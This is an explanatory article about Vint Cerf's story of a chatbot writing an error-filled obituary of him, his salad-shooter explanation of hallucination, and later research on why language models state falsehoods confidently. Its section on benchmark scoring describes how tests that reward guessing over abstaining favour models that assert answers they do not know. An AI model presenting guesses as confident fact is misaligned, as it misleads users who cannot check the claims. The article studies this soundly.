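# Vint Cerf's explanation of why large language models state errors with confidence

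## What happened when Vint Cerf asked a chatbot to write about him?

In 2023 and 2024, the American computer scientist Vint Cerf told several audiences that a chatbot had gotten facts about his life wrong. He used the story to explain why large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones. He compared them to a salad shooter, a kitchen gadget that chops vegetables and sprays the pieces into a bowl.

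Cerf and Robert Kahn designed TCP/IP, the protocols that let separate computer networks exchange data and so work as a single internet. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Vint Cerf*, lists prizes including the 2004 Turing Award and a term as president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) from 2012 to 2014. He joined Google in October 2005 as a vice president and chief internet evangelist, and he held that post throughout the period when he told the story. He left in the summer of 2026. CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Dave Patterson announced at a conference on 30 June that Cerf, then 83, would retire the following week.

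A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, notes that automated next-word prediction goes back decades. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unfounded statement by a model.

### The talk in Mountain View

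The earliest accounts of Cerf's story come from 13 February 2023, when he spoke at the TechSurge summit, which the venture capital firm Celesta Capital held at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023), a news report from the same day, Cerf had asked ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released the previous November, for his own bio, and it "got a bunch of things wrong". None of the reports of the talk specifies the errors. Prakash (2023), in *‘Father of the internet’ Vint Cerf tells investors to think*, a piece for Fortune, described the biography as full of factual inaccuracies, a rather stronger claim than Cerf's quoted words support. Business Insider's *'Father of the internet' sounds the alarm on the gold rush* (2023) reported only that the answer had errors. Both articles relayed a report by CNBC.

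Cerf's second, smaller complaint was that a chatbot had left out an emoji he asked it to put at the end of a sentence. Business Insider reports that the chatbot apologized after he pointed out the omission; Prakash mentions the apology but not what prompted it. The chatbot had failed to follow an instruction rather than made a false statement, and the later accounts don't mention the incident. Cerf also urged the investors in the room not to invest in chatbots merely because the topic was hot.

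His exact words that day are slightly uncertain because the published versions differ. SiliconANGLE quotes him warning of "an elegantly expressed lie" and saying that chatbots are far from "the awareness we want". The organiser's transcript, Celesta Capital's *Tech Trends Outlook* (2023), has "an eloquently expressed lie" and "real conscious intellect", and says that the firm edited the discussion slightly. The transcript covers only part of the conversation and omits the biography. The only source for the wording of the request is *Computing pioneer criticizes ChatGPT AI tech for making things up*, an unsigned and garbled copy of a news report, in which Cerf recalls typing "Write me a biography of Vint Cerf."

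Cerf's talk came at an awkward time for Google. A week earlier the company had announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, and an advertisement for Bard had shown it getting a fact wrong. Olson (2023), in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value on the Wednesday, five days before the talk. The Conversation's *Google’s search business doesn’t have to be killed by AI chatbots* explains that Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of planets outside the solar system, which the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken. Cerf later reported that the text about him contained the same type of error, crediting an achievement to the wrong party.

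SiliconANGLE raised the objection that Cerf, as a Google vice president, was not a disinterested critic of ChatGPT, and conceded that it might have some merit. Business Insider noted that Google had declared an internal "code red" over the threat ChatGPT might pose to its search engine, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into Bing, a direct competitor. Cerf's choice of examples also left him open to the objection. When someone asked whether generative AI had any better use than writing fiction, he answered "Snake oil", but his example of a tool used where it works well was AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from Alphabet's own DeepMind.

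However, Cerf also included his employer in the criticism. Prakash and others quoted him as saying "Everybody's talking about ChatGPT or Google's version of that", and he went on to say that it did not always work as "we" would like. He mentioned the two products together the week after Google's had embarrassed the company, which would have been an odd way to disparage a competitor. He was also still telling the story in June 2024, long after Google had its own chatbot on the market. His conflict of interest, as an employee of a competitor of the firm whose chatbot he was describing, matters mostly because nobody else saw the biography.

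John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman and a former president of Stanford University, spoke at the same event and was warmer about chatbots. In the transcript of his session, published in Celesta Capital's *Tech Trend Outlook* (2023), he says he was impressed by ChatGPT's command of language and by how much it got right, at a fairly superficial level. But he also says it was "always confident that it has the right answer even when it doesn't", the same flaw Cerf had run into. In remarks to CNBC, reprinted by Newsio (2023), Hennessy said Google had hesitated to turn its own technology into a product because it didn't think the technology was ready, and he cited the technology's wrong answers as one reason. He thought a truly useful tool for the general public was one to two years away.

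Hennessy's account suited Alphabet because it presented the company's late start as prudence. But he praised ChatGPT more than Cerf did, though he had more reason to disparage it. The two men agreed about the errors but not about how much they mattered, so they do not seem to have been repeating an agreed company position.

### From biography to obituary

Cerf had earlier described the text as a biography, but in Fast Company's *Internet pioneer Vint Cerf*, an interview published in the spring, he said he had got "one of these things" to write his obituary. He also described for the first time what was wrong with it. The text credited him with "stuff that other people did" and credited other people with things he had done. He called this conflating, meaning that true facts had been joined wrongly, and remembered wondering how it had happened.

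Cerf explained his surprise in an interview from the same spring for InfoFire, a series of conversations about information science. Urs, in *Is AI the Future of Everything?*, reports that he had thought the task would be easy and expected better accuracy because obituaries are boilerplate and a huge amount of information about him exists. A chatbot may get an obscure engineer's career wrong because it had little information, but that is harder to argue for Cerf, whose life journalists, encyclopedias and prize committees have been writing about for decades.

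Cerf then published the story himself in his column "Large Language Models", in the August 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. He had asked "a publicly available chatbot" to "Write a 700-word obituary for Vint Cerf." The output contained a considerable number of "invented but false statements" about his life and work. The column is the best evidence for the wording of the request because it comes directly from Cerf, not through a reporter or transcriber.

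The fullest list of errors dates from January 2024, when the journalist John Battelle interviewed him for a lecture series at Northeastern University. In the transcript, which Battelle, in *Vint Cerf*, published the following month, Cerf mentions four things:

- The obituary gave a date for his death, which he found "slightly unsettling". Battelle asked whether the date was in the future. It was, Cerf replied, "but not far enough!"
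- It gave him credit for work he had not done.
- It gave other people credit for work that was his.
- When it reached the surviving relatives, it made up family members who, as far as he knew, did not exist.

These errors do not all count equally against the chatbot. An obituary normally includes a date of death, and any date would have been false because Cerf was alive, though a careful human writer would have left a blank or asked. Inventing relatives is more serious, because an obituary has a place for relatives but doesn't require the writer to make any up, and whether a person exists is a matter of fact. Battelle warns readers that the transcript, the most detailed record of what the chatbot wrote about Cerf's life, is itself an edited version of "AI-assisted output".

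Cerf told the story again on 11 June 2024, after a public lecture at the University of Waterloo in Canada, when someone asked about AI's effect on humanity. BetaKit's *Vint Cerf’s internet history lesson at University of Waterloo* paraphrases the story, then gives Cerf's impression of Sigmund Freud diagnosing the machine. It includes the undeserved credit and the extra relatives but leaves out the date of death and the work credited to others. Unlike the other accounts, it mentions that the obituary got some things right.

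### Gaps in the record

It is unclear how many times Cerf ran the experiment. In February 2023 he spoke of a biography, and from the spring onwards of an obituary. If the garbled news copy has the wording right, these were two different requests, and two trials is the more natural reading. But he drew the same moral from both and illustrated it with the same kitchen gadget, and a speaker could easily call the same text a biography one month and an obituary the next. The five obituary accounts agree well enough to be retellings of a single trial, so they count as one observation. None of them dates the trial or mentions a second attempt, either with the same request or with a different chatbot.

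It is also unclear which chatbot Cerf used. SiliconANGLE names ChatGPT as the source of the biography, while Business Insider says only "a chatbot". Urs names ChatGPT as the source of the obituary, but in the interviewer's words rather than in a quotation from Cerf. When quoted directly, Cerf refers to "one of these things", "a publicly available chatbot" or "an AI". He may have wanted to avoid criticizing a competitor, or he may have thought that the brand did not matter to his point. No account gives the model's version, so the errors cannot be used to measure the accuracy of any particular system.

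The interviews and news reports don't print the obituary either. The closest they come is the opening that Cerf recited for Battelle, "We're sorry, Dr. Cerf passed away", and he was plainly speaking from memory. The magazine's summary of his column includes the prompt and his verdict but none of the obituary. Without the text, nobody can count the true and false statements or have a historian check them.

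The lack of detail in Cerf's account matters most for the errors about credit, because "stuff I didn't do" could describe two different failures. The chatbot might have invented an achievement, or it might have repeated a loose phrase from the press. Headlines routinely call Cerf the father of the internet, though he told BetaKit that "an amazing number of people" had contributed to it.

Cerf is about as good a judge of his own career and family as anyone, and he described much the same errors for more than a year. It therefore seems safe to accept that a chatbot wrote a fluent account of his life that contained misplaced credit and made-up relatives. His story doesn't show how much of the account was wrong or how often the same request would have produced errors.

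Cerf returned to the subject in June 2025 with another column for the ACM's magazine, *Revenge of the Bots*. dblp lists him as its only author, though a note at the top says that Gemini, Google's language model, helped with portions of it. In the opening paragraph, before the part he marks as bot-assisted, Cerf recalls his earlier remarks about hallucination and says that "recent experiences" have convinced him that these tools are "increasingly useful and reliable". He adds that Gemini did not put the praise there. He does not say what the experiences were, and he reports no new biography or obituary, so the column does not show whether a later model would have got his life right. The bot-assisted part mentions improvements of 42 to 68 percent from letting a model consult outside documents, but names no study. SiliconANGLE had raised the question of Cerf's employer when he criticized ChatGPT,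 and it applies with more force here because he is praising language models in a column written with help from Google's.

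## How does Cerf explain the errors?

Cerf's explanation is that a language model can turn true statements into false ones because of how it takes text apart and puts it back together. He gave the fullest versions in two interviews in spring 2023. In the one with Urs for InfoFire, he described the process in roughly this order:

1. Training chops the text into tokens, which he called short phrases.
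2. The system works out which token is most likely to come next.
3. It glues likely tokens together, one after the other, to produce an answer.
4. Facts get "conflated with each other in the wrong way", and nothing in the system registers the mistake.

Cerf compared the whole process to a salad shooter, an analogy he had first used at the TechSurge talk. In the longest version, printed by Fast Company, the vegetables stand for facts. A cook feeds carrots, turnips and lettuce into the gadget, which chops them and drops the pieces into a big bowl, and then the cook tosses them some more. Every piece came from a real vegetable, but it is no longer clear which carrot a given piece came from. Cerf said a chatbot similarly pulls up "bits and pieces of factual stuff" and puts them together so that the result is "grammatically credible", which he said was the only credibility the text had.

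### Why true training text isn't enough

Cerf claimed that a model trained only on true text would still produce falsehoods, although people often blame a chatbot's errors on bad training text. In Celesta Capital's transcript of the February 2023 talk, he says that a basis in factual material "doesn't help because of the way it produces text". Hennessy suggested at the same event, according to SiliconANGLE, that developers might have to train models on a more carefully chosen part of the web. If Cerf is right, that would remove errors copied from bad sources but not errors that arise when the model combines good ones.

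Cerf relied mostly on the salad shooter analogy, but there is a simple argument for the claim. A model that gave zero probability to every sentence missing from its training text could only repeat sentences from that text. To write a new obituary, it has to give some probability to sentences that nobody has written before. Some of those sentences are true and some are false, and both kinds can be good English. Unless training has also taught the model to tell them apart, it will give some probability to false ones.

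"Doesn't help" is too strong, though, because training on true text makes true output more likely, even if it doesn't guarantee it. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026 draft) gives the example of a model learning to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf". The model learns a fact about literature by learning to predict words. If the training text had credited the book to someone else, the model would presumably have predicted the wrong name.

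### Next-token prediction, step by step

The gluing in Cerf's account is technically called next-token prediction. A model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program then picks one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

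Suppose a model is writing about Cerf and has reached the words "Vint Cerf invented the". The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and the example treats each phrase as one step, although "World Wide Web" would take several tokens.

| Text so far | Possible continuation | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vint Cerf invented the | internet | 70% |
| | TCP/IP protocols | 15% |
| | World Wide Web | 5% |
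| | anything else | 10% |
| Vint Cerf invented the World Wide Web while working at | CERN | 75% |
| | DARPA | 10% |
| | anything else | 15% |

About one time in twenty, the program will pick "World Wide Web". That is already an error, because Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web, at the European physics laboratory CERN. But the model now has to continue from those words, and the training text associates the Web's invention with CERN. CERN therefore becomes the most likely employer, and Geneva and the year 1989 may well follow. If the program had picked "internet", the most likely employer would probably have been DARPA, the American defence research agency where Cerf did work. Each later step is reasonable given the words before it, but the result credits Cerf with a large part of Berners-Lee's career. He found this kind of misplaced credit in his obituary. In the February talk, Cerf described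 the mechanism as "generating likely sentences from the preamble that it's produced so far".

Always choosing the most likely continuation would prevent this particular error, but not errors that most writers make. Even "Vint Cerf invented the internet", the most likely option in the table, leaves out Robert Kahn and everyone else who worked on it. The probabilities reflect what people tend to write, which is often but not always true.

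Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If a text makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Cerf asked for a 700-word obituary, which might easily make forty claims. At the same accuracy, the chance that all forty are right is about 13%, and the obituary would contain two errors on average.

This result depends partly on the assumption that errors are independent. In the example of the Web, one error made the next claims wrong too. If errors cluster like this, but each claim still has a 95% chance of being correct, more of the texts will be entirely correct and the faulty ones will contain several errors each. The average number of errors stays the same. Cerf's obituary, which contained several kinds of mistake, could have resulted from either independent or clustered errors.

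Cerf thought the same method explained why some tasks go well. He told the TechSurge audience that these systems are powerful at exploiting correlation, which is why machine translation works "remarkably well". A translation program receives the whole original text, which determines most of what the translation should contain. The request for an obituary was one short sentence, so nearly every fact had to come from what the model had retained from training.

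### The confident tone

Cerf explains the confident tone by saying that models learn to write well whether or not they learn what is true. A model can learn grammar and style from every competent sentence in its training text, including the false ones, but only a small share of those sentences bear on where a particular engineer worked in 1973, so its writing and its accuracy are unlikely to improve at the same rate. In a November 2023 interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which mvark's *Dr. Vint Cerf on AI* transcribes in shortened form, Cerf pointed out that a model can write in iambic pentameter because it has taken in all of Shakespeare's plays. He warned that such text can mislead because it is "beautifully well formed".

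A sample in Danqi Chen's *Language Models* (2026), slides for the coding course AddisCoder, shows how much better a model can be at writing fluently than at getting facts right. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, wrote a news story about the course. The story quotes the founder, a "Dr. Nabil Al-Khalil", and describes him as an associate professor at the University of Southern California's School of Cinematic Arts who has taught computer science since 2005. Chen describes the text as fluent, confident and almost entirely invented.

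Next-token prediction also helps explain the even tone. The model's probabilities vary from one step to the next, but the reader sees only the words. In the example above, "World Wide Web" had a probability of 5% and "internet" had 70%, but either would have appeared in the same flat statement. A human writer who was only 5% sure would normally add "perhaps" or look it up.

Reports of the February talk differ on who can't tell false answers from true ones. SiliconANGLE quotes Cerf as saying "You can't tell the difference between an elegantly expressed lie and a fact", which sounds like a remark about readers. Prakash reports him as saying that the chatbots can't distinguish eloquent answers from accurate ones. Cerf probably believed both. In the transcript, the remark comes just after he says that the system "has no clue about what it's doing", and he told Fast Company that false text looks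 believable "especially if you don't know what the facts are". Cerf could spot the errors in his own obituary because he knew the facts, but few people who consult a chatbot already know the facts they are asking about.

Cerf also used Freud's model of the mind to explain why nothing stops a false sentence. Freud divided the mind into the impulsive id, the ego, and the superego that restrains them. At Waterloo in 2024, BetaKit reports, Cerf put on a Freud voice and said the machine had an artificial id and an artificial ego but lacked the artificial "uber ego". A year earlier, he told Fast Company that he suspected, but didn't know "for a fact", that developers were starting to pair the network that generates text with another that supervises it. His example was a chatbot that breaks off and refuses to discuss a subject. That kind of supervisor would catch an offensive answer more easily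 than a wrong employer, since detecting a factual error requires information about the correct answer.

### A world made of text

Cerf's explanation rests on his view that language models do not perceive the real world. He told Urs that they get only a reflection of it, through the texts people have written. In his words, any model of how the world works is "dimly reflected in the statistics of text", and he called the resulting conversation thin. He contrasted the models with a two-year-old who learns what a table is for and soon finds that a box, a chair or a lap can serve the same purpose. He wasn't sure that any AI system could generalize like that.

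He explained apparent empathy in the same way. When NDTV's interviewer asked about engineers who had seen signs of understanding in their conversations with AI systems, Cerf replied that this was "only the verisimilitude of human discourse". People write sympathetic things to each other, and the model has been trained on billions of lines of their writing, so its output sounds sympathetic too. On this account, the claims in the false obituary and the feelings expressed in a sympathetic reply are both based only on text.

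This view is less dismissive than his remark about grammar, because a dim reflection of the world still provides information about it. It is also out of date, since by January 2025 Cerf was writing about "multi-modal" models, which work with images and sound as well as text.

### How well the image fits

Cerf's salad shooter analogy is wrong about several parts of how large language models work. Tokens are usually smaller than the "little phrases" he spoke of. According to *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a course from Google, his employer, a token can be as short as a single character. English tokens mostly match whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin show a German title by Einstein in which 12 words become 27 tokens.

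Correcting this mistake strengthens his case. A machine that works with words and fragments of words can assemble a name that appears nowhere in its training text, which helps explain the made-up relatives in Cerf's obituary and GPT-2's Dr. Al-Khalil. If it could only rearrange phrases, it would have trouble inventing these people, because it would need phrases that already contained their names.

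The bowl is more misleading. A trained model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the model's predictions, rather than a store of chopped text from which it fetches pieces. Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Whatever a model retains about Cerf's career is spread across its parameters, and no one could pick out a separate piece that contains "DARPA".

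The image also leaves out attention, the part of the network that lets each prediction draw on the rest of the passage. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, every attention layer recomputes each token's representation to include information from the tokens around it. GPT-3, the model OpenAI built ChatGPT from, does this in 96 successive layers, each with 96 attention heads.

Cerf's salad shooter comparison fits an n-gram model, an older kind of program, much better. An n-gram model counts how often short sequences of words occur and predicts the next word from those counts. If it looks back only two words, then after "Vint Cerf invented the" it uses only "invented the". It has lost the connection to Cerf that would favor "internet" over "telephone" or "light bulb". A large language model can still use his name at that point, and a thousand words later. When it credits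 Cerf with the Web, it has given the connections between those words too little weight. Cerf's phrase about the system mixing facts because "it doesn't know any better" suggests a cruder program than the one that wrote his obituary.

Cerf himself supplied the best counterexample to his salad shooter comparison. In the interview with Battelle, he recalled that a colleague at Google had asked a chatbot to reverse a random string of characters. It did so, then added a working Python program for the job without being asked. A random string is very unlikely to have appeared in the training text, forwards or backwards, so the model can't have got the answer by reassembling pieces of sentences about it. Cerf concluded that nobody understood these systems deeply enough to write rules for how they work, which is a much more modest claim than the comparison, since the salad shooter makes them sound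 simple.

None of this makes the obituary accurate or undermines the claim about true training text. That claim requires only that a model can write new sentences and sometimes gives a false one too much probability, however it stores what it has learned. Many researchers explain hallucination in similar terms. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, attributes its persistence to the way models predict the next likely word from statistical patterns.

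### The blurry JPEG

Four days before Cerf's talk, the New Yorker published a rival analogy by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) compared the chatbot to a lossy image file, which saves space by discarding detail and fills the gaps with estimates when opened. He imagined compressing all the text on the web to 1% of its size. The exact words would be lost, and a query would return only the gist. On this view, hallucinations are compression artifacts. Chiang argued that if a program has discarded 99% of the original, we should expect it to fabricate a large part of its output.

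The one per cent figure was for a thought experiment, but it is close to the real figure for Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per parameter and about four characters per token, the model takes up a little over one per cent of the space its training text would need. Chiang's image therefore describes storage better than Cerf's, which is weakest on this point.

In Chiang's image details are lost, while in Cerf's they survive but are no longer firmly connected to each other. If lost detail were the only problem, a model should do well on someone as famous as Cerf, as he had expected. Weak connections could still cause errors, particularly mix-ups between people whom journalists describe in nearly the same words, as they do the various fathers of the internet and the Web.

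Chiang's opening example, however, is closer to Cerf's explanation than to the blurry picture. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. Because the labels looked similar, the copier's compression software had stored only one and used it three times. The number was sharp and correct for one room, but the copier had also attached it to the other two, which is conflation in Cerf's sense. The two explanations may therefore describe one process, in which a system short of space merges similar items and then attributes facts about one to another.

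Neither image accounts for much of the role of chance. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, instead compares the process to concentrating and reconstituting orange juice. Training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from juice, and generating text adds randomness back, which gives some version of the original but not the same one. This fits the worked example, where a random draw led to the error, and it would explain why the same request can produce a correct biography one time and a wrong one the next.

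### The refinement of January 2025

In an essay for the study *Being Human in 2035*, Cerf (2025) repeated that models produce "counter-factual output even if trained on factual material", but he no longer used the salad shooter comparison. He now attributed the errors partly to "a lack of context during the weight training", the stage that sets the model's parameters. In his view, the "fill in the blanks" method and backpropagation, which adjusts the parameters after each prediction, do not fully account for the contexts in which tokens appear.

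This explanation is closer to how the systems work, since Cerf now refers to weights and training instead of chopping and spraying. But "fill in the blanks" better describes models like BERT, which learn to restore hidden words using the text on both sides. The models behind chatbots learn to predict each word from only the text before it. His complaint about context is also hard to sustain if he means the surrounding words, because attention is designed to take them into account and a model can use tens of thousands of them.

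Cerf's explanation is easier to defend if "context" means the circumstances of the text. Basic next-token training rewards a correct guess equally whether the passage comes from an encyclopedia, a novel or a joke, and no separate signal marks which of them is true. Cerf didn't say which sense he meant. He thought remedies such as training on human feedback and giving the model more text to work from could steer output away from errors, though not perfectly. In February 2023 he had been more pessimistic about feedback because he thought people could supply very little of it compared with the amount of text a model takes in.

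## Does later research support his explanation?

A mathematical proof now supports, within limits, Cerf's claim that a model trained only on true text would still produce falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) assumed error-free training text and derived a minimum rate at which a model will still produce errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

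### True text, false output

The proof links writing to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take it. If the model gives a statement a probability above a fixed threshold (1 divided by the number of possible false statements), that counts as a verdict of "valid". The model can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to false output:

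- It can put false statements above the threshold. If it does so for 30% of them, those statements together make up at least 30% of what it writes.
- It can put true statements below the threshold. A well-fitted model still gives the right total share of its output to low-probability statements. The true ones are too few to fill that share, so false ones fill the rest.

Adding the two gives the bound:

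error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The 2 is there because each kind of statement makes up half of the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero.

Birthdays are the standard example because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the middle term is tiny. If the training text never gives the date, a model that names one is almost certain to be wrong.

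Kalai and colleagues estimated how many facts the text leaves out using a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model (one trained only to predict the next token) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a sampling term from that minimum, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the simple rule works only for large training sets.

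The proof by Kalai and colleagues supports Cerf's conclusion but not his mechanism. It doesn't use next-token prediction, and they remark that people also produce one word at a time. A machine that composed whole paragraphs at once would face the same bound, so generating text token by token can't be the underlying cause.

A program can still avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputting "I don't know." The proof doesn't rule this out because such a program is badly calibrated as a model of language. The proof also doesn't show how often a finished chatbot will err, because developers train base models further before releasing them.

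Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the theory in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that its definition of error does not depend on whether a statement is true, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version makes it possible to count only false statements as errors.

Evidence that models make more errors about rare concepts is mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rare in their training text. But *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no such effect when models assigned codes to medical terms. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models made up a code for it was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.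 However, the researchers measured how common each concept was by counting it in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a diagnosis that is common in hospitals may have a code that rarely appears on the web.

### Mixed-up facts

Cerf called the errors in his obituary conflation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described a similar failure in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In what they called "knowledge overshadowing," one part of a question dominates another, and the model answers as if the second part weren't there.

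The following year, the group measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch on two sets of artificial sentences, one common and one rare. Sentences in the two sets shared most of their tokens but ended differently. An English equivalent would be "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If a model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common phrase has overshadowed the rare one.

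The researchers varied the ratio of common to rare sentences from 2:1 to 100:1, and the error rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore added about as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also rose with the length of the shared wording and, more surprisingly, with the size of the model. The fitted curves predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on questions about places, times and other subjects with an average relative error of 8.0%, or about four percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

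No training sentence was wrong, so the experiment supports Cerf's claims that models conflate facts and that they can do so even when trained on true text. But it differs greatly from his obituary example, because the pretraining sentences were strings of random tokens and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. A more similar case comes from a working chatbot, DeepSeek's V3 model. When the researchers asked it who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, it named Kaplan, who wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws.

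In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether much stronger models mix up real people. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described someone who could be either of the two, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. The models had no web access and had to choose a name. The researchers also asked separately about the facts needed for each choice, to see whether the model had them.

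| Model | Wrong, low reasoning effort | Wrong, high reasoning effort | Low-effort errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% |

The last column is the best evidence for Cerf's idea that a model can put sound pieces together wrongly. More than half of each model's low-effort errors came on pairs for which it had answered both separate questions correctly. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs that are easy to confuse. Gemini's lead is also suspect, because Gemini helped write the questions.

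Hu and colleagues also found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, so the models don't simply replace obscure people with famous ones. They suspect that narrower associations, such as the link between a person and an award or an institution, cause the errors, but they couldn't inspect the training text to check. On this evidence, Cerf's fame should have helped him, as he expected, because all the models did better when one of the candidates was in the top 1% for fame. They still made mistakes in those cases.

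### Whether the model "knows any better"

Cerf said that a model mixes up facts because "it doesn't know any better". Researchers at Anthropic found a more complicated explanation when they traced the internal steps by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and then strengthened or suppressed them to see whether the answer changed.

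When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and replied that it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, produced this reply. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then artificially activated the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport more or less at random, in one case chess.

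The default can fail without any tampering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer about him too.

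So a model can have some internal signal of whether it knows a subject, which resembles the supervisor that Cerf, borrowing from Freud, said the machine lacked. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in other models and used them to cause both refusals and fabrications. The signal is an imperfect guide because a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer.

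These are selected cases from one small commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they often had to push the features far beyond their normal strength. Switching on the unknown-name features also did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, which suggests they found only part of the mechanism.

### The reward for guessing

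In his explanation, Cerf says little about why a chatbot guesses when it could admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. The usual scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right is worth giving. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the 60% answer earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and the model does better to abstain.

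Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that guessing pays only above the threshold. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (Their paper prints 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.)

The same incentive may help explain the confident tone. A test that asks for a date gives a point for a correct "30 September" but none for "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, each time telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

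Their argument is a calculation about incentives, and they didn't train models under both kinds of scoring to compare the results. It also suits OpenAI to blame tests that the whole industry uses. But the calculation is hard to dispute, and it adds a cause that Cerf missed, which is that developers may be selecting models for their tendency to guess.

### What probably went wrong in the obituary

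Nobody has the text of Cerf's obituary or access to the internal activity of the model that wrote it, so any explanation of its errors is an inference. But the errors seem to have had different causes.

The misplaced credit looks like conflation. In the Karpathy example, a model credits a famous person with a famous paper from the same field. Cerf's name, like Karpathy's, would have been familiar enough to suppress any default refusal.

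Rarity is a better fit for the invented relatives, since far fewer documents discuss Cerf's family than his protocols. A model that has weak information about his relatives and is not rewarded for leaving a gap would tend to fill it with plausible names.

The date of death needs neither explanation, since a request for a living man's obituary itself calls for one.

### Three later articles about Cerf

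LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia written by language models, offers a partial repeat of Cerf's trial. It has three articles about him, each by a named model working from memory without looking anything up. All three give his birth date and birthplace correctly, and all three credit him with TCP/IP. They also contain errors:

- GPT-5-mini's article has Cerf returning to Stanford for his doctorate. He did return to Stanford, but to teach, after taking his doctorate at UCLA. It also describes work on vision impairment with Gallaudet University, which serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Cerf's own disability is hearing loss.
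- The Llama 3.3-70B article dates his master's degree to 1967 instead of 1970. It names Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory he worked in, as a doctoral supervisor alongside Gerald Estrin, who actually supervised him. It also gives him a part in developing HTTP, the protocol of the Web, which was Berners-Lee's work.
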